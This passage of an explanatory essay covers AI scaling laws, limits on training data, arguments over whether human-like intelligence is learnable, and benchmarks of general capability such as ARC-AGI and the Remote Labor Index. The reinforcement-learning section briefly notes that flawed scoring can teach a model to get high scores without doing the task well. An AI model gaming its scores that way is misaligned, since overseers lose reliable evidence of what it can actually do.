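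In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the reducible error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the reducible error due to limited data.

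Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from a published chart by measuring the position and colour of each dot. Their constants differ from the originals, most of all in the data term:

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 re-fit | Standard error of the re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
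| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original fit was inaccurate because Hoffmann's fitting software stopped before it found the best values. The fit's constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team used about 20 for their largest model, Chinchilla, and their two other methods of analysis supported that ratio, as does the re-fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original advice on balancing model size and data.

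Training a model of this kind takes approximately

C = 6ND

operations, where C is the training compute in FLOP. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out the slopes takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

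### What 33,000 times more computation would do

Suppose a developer has 33,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla used, the gain from thirty years of Moore's law. The best split is almost even, so model size and data each grow by a factor of about √33,000, or 180. The size term then falls by a factor of 180^0.3478, or about 6.1, and the data term by a factor of 180^0.3658, or about 6.7.

| | Chinchilla | With 33,000 times the computation |
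|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 13 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 250 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| Error from limited data | 0.075 | 0.011 |
| Error that always remains | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total prediction error | 1.974 | 1.842 |

The reducible error falls more than sixfold, but the total error falls by only 7%. The average probability the model assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 15.9%.

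The small drop in average error after thirty years of progress hides the most important gains. Many tokens are easy for any decent model to predict, and many others, such as the name of a new character in a story, are unpredictable. The answer to a difficult calculation may be one token in a million. A model that learned to work out such answers would be far more useful, but its average error would hardly change.

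The formula therefore predicts how much error will fall, but not which skills will appear or at what model size. It also doesn't give an error level at which a model becomes generally intelligent. Anyone who believes that scaling will or won't produce general intelligence needs a further argument linking prediction error to ability.

The numbers are also uncertain. The exponents have standard errors of 0.02, and shifting them by that much in either direction changes the sixfold improvement to between 5.5 and 7.4 times. The original constants would give 4.4 times for the data term and 5.8 for the size term. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) warns that formulas fitted to small numbers of training runs have wide margins of error. The model in this example is also about 800 times as large as the largest one Hoffmann's team used for the fit, so the trend might change between those sizes.

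A scaling law also describes one way of building and training a model. Its constants change if researchers find a method that lets a model learn more from each token, or if they use better data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study finding that developers with higher-quality text should use fewer tokens per parameter.

### Learning from practice and thinking for longer

A model that only predicts text learns to continue it as people would, including their mistakes. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, a person or program scores the result, and the training software makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. If a model tries the same algebra problem 16 times and gets it right four times, the software makes those four solutions more likely and the other 12 less likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can find methods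 that its training text did not contain. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, which is easier to get for a proof or a computer program than for advice on a family quarrel.

Reinforcement learning turns computation into training data, since each attempt uses some processing and produces something to learn from. It can fail in two ways that faster chips do not fix. If none of the attempts succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to get high scores without doing the task well.

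Developers can also use more computation when someone runs the finished model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do that in 1.4 seconds at full speed. The steps let the model break a problem into parts, store intermediate results in its own text and go back after detecting a mistake. This resembles a chess program's search, but the model itself has to select which steps to explore.

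Repeated attempts are another way to use the extra computation. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of success, and 500 tries give more than 99%. These percentages hold only if the tries are independent, and real ones are less so because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also needs some way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs. Cheaper hardware can thus make a rare success dependable by allowing more tries, but it can't by itself produce a success when p is zero.

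Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, links the share of work tasks that AI can do to the computation used to train AI systems and the computation used to run them. The paper traces this approach partly to Moravec's 1976 essay. The link is an assumption of the model, so its forecasts aren't evidence that more computation will automate more tasks. The paper also acknowledges that the model leaves out the availability and quality of data.

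### Whether developers will run out of data

The worked example needs 250 trillion tokens of training text, which faster chips do not provide. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that data will therefore limit AI even if hardware and algorithms keep improving. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, supposes that developers already use 10% of all books and the internet, so using all of it would give them only ten times as much text. Recording everyone's daily life with cameras would add more data, but the author thinks most of it would be much less informative than books, in which people have already condensed what they know.

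The scaling law predicts the effect of such a limit. If the developer in the example could add no text to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, all the extra computation would have to go into a larger model. The data term would stay at 0.075, so the reducible error would only halve, however fast the chips became. With ten times as much text, the error would fall to about a quarter.

Both estimates are probably too optimistic. They assume models trained on far fewer tokens than they have parameters, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits such models badly. Five of Hoffmann's models had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of them had errors up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. Developers have also used up much of the easy gain. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, on almost 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times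 as many as Chinchilla.

Commenters on the post argued that more efficient methods must be possible because humans learn from far less text than language models do. The author agreed that better algorithms would probably turn up but questioned the comparison. Evolution may have prepared the brain for much of what it has to learn, so a child may not start from nothing as an untrained network does. Even if the comparison is sound, it shows only that better methods are possible, not when researchers will find them.

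Models can also produce their own training material. The author accepted that this works in chess, Go and the video game StarCraft, because a computer can simulate these games exactly, but argued that nobody can simulate the real world well enough. Mathematics and programming are closer to the games, since software can check a formal proof or run a program and test its output. Models can therefore practise mathematics without new human text, and AI has recently assisted with proofs in several branches of the field.

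The objection is much stronger for skills that depend on the physical world or on other people. A robot has to handle real objects at some point, and a new drug has to go through trials in patients, and faster chips don't shorten either process. A shortage of data would therefore slow progress unevenly. Gains would be largest in fields where a computer can check the results, so AI could become superb at mathematics but remain mediocre at physical work such as plumbing.

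### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved mathematically that learning human-like intelligence from examples is computationally intractable, even with perfect data. They infer that AI systems built in the next few decades are extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

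They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free records of what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. Random guessing succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. The program only has to behave like a person more often than that by a margin ε(n), which can be small but must not shrink faster than some power of 1/n. Her method doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

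The proof connects this task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance in the paper. The problem supplies sample inputs, each paired with an answer of 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short, fast program gives the right answer every time or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The goal is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that, under a standard and widely believed assumption of complexity theory, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time as the inputs get longer.

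Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat this several times. If any of the programs did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, a perfect program almost certainly would not exist. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but that problem has no fast solution, so according to the paper she can't have such a method.

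If they are right, hardware gains would contribute almost nothing. If the computation needed for learning doubled with each extra bit in the description of a situation, the fifteen doublings in thirty years of Moore's law would let engineers handle descriptions only fifteen bits longer, about two characters of text. New learning methods would not help either, because the theorem covers every possible one.

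Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argued that the proof's weak point is how it treats the data. Dr. Ingenia's samples are introduced as records of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on samples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including artificial ones that look nothing like human behaviour. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn everything of that kind, but this does not show that human behaviour is one of the things that can't be learned.

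Guerzhoy tested the argument by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, but AlexNet did so in 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is trivial.

Both tasks can be learned because their data have structure, as does human behaviour. The rules of chess, for example, exclude almost all the moves an arbitrary source could produce. A learning method can also have built-in tendencies that suit its data. AlexNet is a type of network that suits natural images particularly well, and another design may suit human behaviour.

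Van Rooij and colleagues address the objection that today's AI already behaves in strikingly human ways. They reply that the resemblance disappears under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. But their theorem requires a system to do only slightly better than chance. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply to a letter, so a chatbot that often writes a sensible one is far above that level. The theorem also applies as situations grow longer without limit, so it does not specify a length at which a system must fail.

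The proof might be repaired by showing that some important part of human behaviour is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and a few algorithms, such as those used to encrypt messages, produce output that nobody can predict from examples alone. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. People usually need pen and paper for such calculations, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has a much easier task. If the training data also include the algorithm's code, the learner does not have to work it out from examples. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like intelligence can be learned from data, and neither side has the mathematical description of human behaviour that a proof would need.

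## How to tell general capability from a collection of narrow skills

A phone can play chess, translate a menu and find the quickest route across a city, but it uses a separate program for each. Counting the tasks that a machine can do therefore doesn't show that it is generally intelligent. Researchers have built tests of at least four things that bear on the question:

- breadth, the range of different mental tasks that one system can do
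- transfer, whether its skills carry over to tasks that it did not train on
- learning efficiency, how much practice it needs to pick up something new
- reliability, how consistently it succeeds at what it can do

A phone with enough apps would do well on breadth and reliability but badly on transfer and learning.

### Breadth: ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and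 colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and turned the rest into ten, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
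| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

To score on long-term storage, a system has to keep what it has recently learned, such as the plot of a film it watched some time ago or a user's correction that it should keep applying without a reminder. An employee who couldn't do this would need retraining every morning. A language model's parameters do not change while people use it, and neither model earned a point.

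The Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* website gives the same two totals, but these scores are now old, since several generations of models have followed GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent and carry out a task in many steps, but he gives no score.

The total also depends on how one combines the ten abilities. A plain average lets strength in mathematics make up for an inability to remember. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different score for this reason. One simple way to penalise imbalance is the power mean,

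M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where each s is the score on one ability, from 0 to 1. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. If p is ½, GPT-5 gets 49%. As p approaches 0, a single zero pulls the total down to zero. Psychology does not settle which version is right: *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the weights and the method of adding up among the choices that the theory leaves open.

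The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that GPT-5 lacks something that most people have and that the list of ten abilities omits. One example is a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the haircut they asked for and then tells them they look awful. The writer finds it hard to say what the missing ability is, which makes the objection hard to test. But psychologists found the abilities on the list by studying how people differ, so the list could easily omit something that nearly everyone can do.

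### Transfer: work that clients paid for

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's skills carry over from training to real commissions. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. An AI agent does each project from start to finish. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators then compare the result with a professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

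When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Cheaper chips can explain little of this increase. Over those thirteen months, hardware price-performance would have grown about 1.55-fold at its long-run pace, while the automation rate rose more than sixteenfold. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a small improvement in a model can lift many projects from just below the professional standard to just above it. Developers also spent more on training, improved their methods and gave the models better software for working as agents.

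The index has a weakness as a test of transfer. Its projects are real, but the models trained on a great deal of material from the same fields, so they are already familiar with things like architectural drawings. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are also well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelance animator, for example, also has to find clients and work out what they want.

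### Learning efficiency: games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain skill by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. If one player masters a new game in ten rounds and another needs a million, they may end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Leaving out some detail, Chollet's measure is the average over many tasks of

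difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Difficulty here means how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already seen. Deep Blue would score badly because its engineers gave it so much knowledge of chess.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the goal as making tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first version, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second version uses longer chains of rules. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and five minutes for one from the second.

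The third version consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover by experiment what each action does. The score compares how many actions the player takes to finish each level with how many people take. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

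| Version | An early top score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, in a 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24%, in a 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | below 1%, in March 2026 | 81.2% with the standard setup, 100% with the developer's own |

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that larger language models kept failing the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark for years, until developers let them reason at length before answering. Even the models of early 2026 did poorly without that step. More training compute alone was therefore not enough for these puzzles, although reasoning at length also uses compute.

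On ARC-AGI-3, a better way of keeping memories during a game improved scores more than extra computation did. The "setup" is the software that shows the model each screen and determines what it remembers between moves. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while OpenAI's own setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which was also cheaper to run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect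 for an older model.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, had reached 100% with OpenAI's setup and 70.3% with the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. In the same year's contest on the second version, a much smaller system scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard. It had 76 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla, and no earlier training on other data. Its score beat that of the previous year's winning entry, though on a different set of puzzles.

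With OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. But Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge, and the number of actions leaves out everything the model learned in training. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games. There are signs that this happened with earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

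### Reliability: easy questions, asked repeatedly

A generally capable assistant should get easy work right every time, and solving hard problems does not guarantee that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with small variations, such as different names or layouts.

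The researchers put every question to each model six times. If a model answered correctly c times, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or a third. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so a model needs 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose it gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right. Its accuracy is 96%, but its consistency score for that family is only 33%.

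The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% for consistency. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The errors must therefore cluster, with the models almost perfect on most questions and failing repeatedly on a few. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Cheaper computation would let models reason for longer, but that would not fix most of these mistakes.

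People make mistakes on these questions too. Human volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each family, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped questions that fewer than three in four people solved. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with 86%. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so the exam is good at finding AI models' weak spots but can't establish that people are more reliable in general.

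### Why a common factor does not prove general intelligence

Some researchers look for generality in the pattern of scores across many tests. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in law and translation, perhaps one underlying ability is responsible. Factor analysis is the standard way to examine such patterns. In its simplest form, it describes the score x of model i on test j as

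x_ij = λ_j × g_i + e_ij.

Here g_i is model i's level on a factor that all the tests share, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly test j depends on that factor, and e_ij is whatever is specific to model i on test j. If the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations.

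In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied this method to 591 language models and 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. This is evidence that scale improves many skills at once. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only accumulated knowledge.

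Scores on different tasks can share a common factor even if no common ability produces them. If expensive phones came with better separate programs for chess, translation and navigation than cheap phones, scores on the three tasks would rise together across phones, and factor analysis would show a strong general factor that reflected price. For language models, the general factor may partly reflect how much their developers spent on training.

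Correlations alone can't distinguish one general ability from many narrow ones, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose three tests draw at random on 81%, 64% and 49% of a thousand unrelated small skills. Any two tests will share some skills by chance, and their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their percentages. For the first two, that is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. The other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56, so all three are the same as in the example with a single factor.

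Factor analysis also describes only differences between systems, so if every model scores zero on a test, the ability that test measures does not appear in the results. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories. A study of models like them could find a strong general factor and still miss this shared inability.

A common factor also does not guarantee success on the next test. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Opus 5.

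The psychologist Steven Pinker drew the same distinction for people in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Pinker wrote that the general factor in human IQ tests sums up many things that make a brain efficient, but is not a mechanism. He compared it to horsepower, which is a useful measure of an engine but does not explain how a car moves.

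### One model in unrelated fields

A single system's success in fields that have little in common is better evidence of general capability. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a narrow success by this standard, because it can only forecast weather. AFP reported in November 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that in the season up to early September, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths beat the official US ones by up to 30%.

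General-purpose models have succeeded at tasks that differ much more from one another. By July 2026 people using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns whether certain systems of polynomial equations can always be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In the autumn, according to AFP, an engineer named Carter Church took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

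It helps to look at one model's results across many tasks, because two successes by different models do not make either model general. Astra deciphered the letter, learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and matched professionals on about a fifth of the freelance projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and leading results in cybersecurity and in operating a computer. Astra is much broader than MYCIN or Deep Blue, but it does not have the full range of human abilities, since it fell short of professionals on most of the freelance projects.

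### Dreyfus and Mitchell on first steps

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising what he called the first-step fallacy, the belief that every improvement in a program, however small, is a step on a continuous path to human-level AI. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the objection in her 2021 essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, arguing that researchers keep mistaking narrow success for the start of general intelligence and are then surprised by how hard it is to give machines common sense.

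Computer chess ratings rose for sixty years without helping computers do anything else, which supports the view that progress in a narrow skill need not lead to general intelligence. The growing number of tasks AI can do is not enough to answer this, since a system could collect many narrow skills without becoming general. Stronger evidence of generality is that the recent gains have come from single models, and that some were on tests designed to exclude prepared skills. A model trained mainly on text made some progress in a game whose rules nobody had told it, which would be unexpected if narrow skills could never lead to general ability.

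Forecasts that extrapolate a total score can mislead. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 (27%, March 2023) and GPT-5 (57%, August 2025) reaches 100% in early 2029. But no model can get above 90% without storing long-term memories, and both models scored zero on that ability. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* distinguishes gaps that routine engineering can close from those that need a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the transformer. The total score does not show which of these the last ten points will require.

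### Pinker and LeCun on whether the idea makes sense

Pinker doubts that there is a general capability to measure. He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a clever strategy for winning a basketball game is a stupid one for losing it on purpose. He therefore expected no general intelligence from AI, "just better and better gadgets".

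Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of general intelligence but offered an example he thought would settle the matter: a program that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. If such a program is possible, whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

Aaronson imagined a program as good as Einstein, then sped it up a thousandfold. Moore's law would provide that speed-up in ten doublings, or twenty years. Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and that science would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. Aaronson answered that the program already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possibilities before he sped it up. Pinker is right about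 the experiments. Aaronson has the stronger argument about the search for theories, but only because his example assumes such a program, which faster hardware does not supply.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that even people lack general intelligence. In late 2025 he illustrated this with the optic nerve. If each of its million fibres either fires or does not, the nerve can carry 2^1,000,000 different signals. A simple visual task assigns a yes or no to each signal, so there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, can be arranged in at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ ways, so it can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of those tasks. LeCun argues that people feel general because they can't imagine the tasks they are unable to do.

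Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Almost all the tasks in LeCun's count are random lists of answers that nobody would want to produce. LeCun's argument rules out a machine that can do everything, but not one that can do or learn roughly what people can. Pinker's objection is stronger against vague talk of superintelligence than against a list of human abilities, because one can test whether the same system deciphers letters, learns games and draws up floor plans without settling what intelligence is.

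### Szabo on specialised machines

Pinker also asked why anyone would care whether the best self-driving car was a good babysitter. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, had made a similar argument from economics. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers took over mental work one piece at a time, beginning with arithmetic. Szabo argued that even if somebody built a general intelligence, specialised machines would easily beat it in the market.

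DeepMind's hurricane model suggests that this is right for some tasks. A specialised system is worth building when

number of jobs × saving per job > cost of building it.

If a specialised system costs $1 million to build and saves $1 a job, counting both lower running costs and better results, it needs a million jobs to pay for itself. Hurricane forecasting can justify a specialised system because many people need forecasts every year and a better one can save lives. Hardly anyone would pay engineers to build a machine for reading one letter from 1809, and much of what people do at work is also too varied to justify building a system for each task. A general model spreads its cost over all these small tasks.

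General models can also make specialised tools. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code during a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to navigate, another to handle fights and a third to predict the guards' patrols. If a general model can produce such tools in minutes, they cost less to build, and specialised programs and general intelligence are no longer alternatives to each other.

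Cheaper hardware also favours general models by reducing one of their main disadvantages, which is that they use far more computation per job than a small program written for the purpose. If computation becomes 33,000 times cheaper, an extra cost of $1 a job shrinks to a fraction of a cent, while the engineers who would build the specialised program cost as much as before.

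## Whether hardware also brings the missing ideas

A sceptic can accept that today's models are far broader than Deep Blue and still deny that faster chips made them so. If engineers had kept the methods of 1997 and only sped up the processors, they would now have a stronger chess machine and little else. The breadth came from methods that people had to invent, such as the transformer, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. If general intelligence needs a few more ideas like these, buying chips will not be enough to get them.

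A comparison of two OpenAI models supports this argument. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same prediction error after their initial training on text. But o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

But the argument assumes that researchers would have found the same methods on much slower computers, which seems unlikely given the history of the transformer.

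### How the transformer depended on its hardware

Before 2017, language programs mostly used recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time. After each token it updates a summary of everything it has read so far:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t).

Here x_t is the token at position t and h_t is the summary after reading it. The network can't compute the summary for the thousandth token until it has processed the previous 999, so a chip with thousands of cores can't run those steps in parallel.

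A transformer replaces the running summary with a weighted sum over the text:

y_t = Σ w_ts × v_s.

The list of numbers v_s represents token s, and the weight w_ts expresses how relevant token s is to token t. Within each layer, no sum depends on the result of another. During training the whole passage is already available, so a graphics chip can process all its tokens at once. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, gives this as one of the transformer's main advantages. It would have mattered much less on a computer that did one calculation at a time.

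The team trained its larger model on eight graphics chips in three and a half days, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At a million operations a second, the speed of a typical AI researcher's machine before 1990, the same run would have taken about 730,000 years. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about a trillion operations a second, so it would have taken almost nine months. Nobody would have given a few language researchers that much time on it for one trial.

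AlexNet has a similar history. Its basic design dates from the 1980s, but researchers needed graphics chips and a million labelled photographs to show how well a large version worked. LeCun (2019) told chip designers in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced the course of neural-network research.

### Measuring the gain from better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and asking how much computation each method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was AlexNet's result on ImageNet, where the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They trained later networks until each matched that score and counted the operations:

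training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes.

By 2019, the most efficient network could be trained to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation than AlexNet needed in 2012. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Moore's law made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same period, so better methods reduced the cost of this particular result more than better chips did.

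The figure of 44 is fairly sensitive to how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the figure would have been 30 if training had stopped there. The method also leaves out the largest advances, including AlexNet itself, because it starts counting only after somebody has reached the target. Hernandez and Brown thought that matching AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, by scaling up an earlier game-playing method could easily have taken a thousand times as much computation.

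Effective compute combines the gains from methods and machines. It is the amount of computation developers would have needed to get the same results with the old methods. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000 and methods became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million.

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. That seems to be false for the most important methods.

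### Gains that appear only at scale

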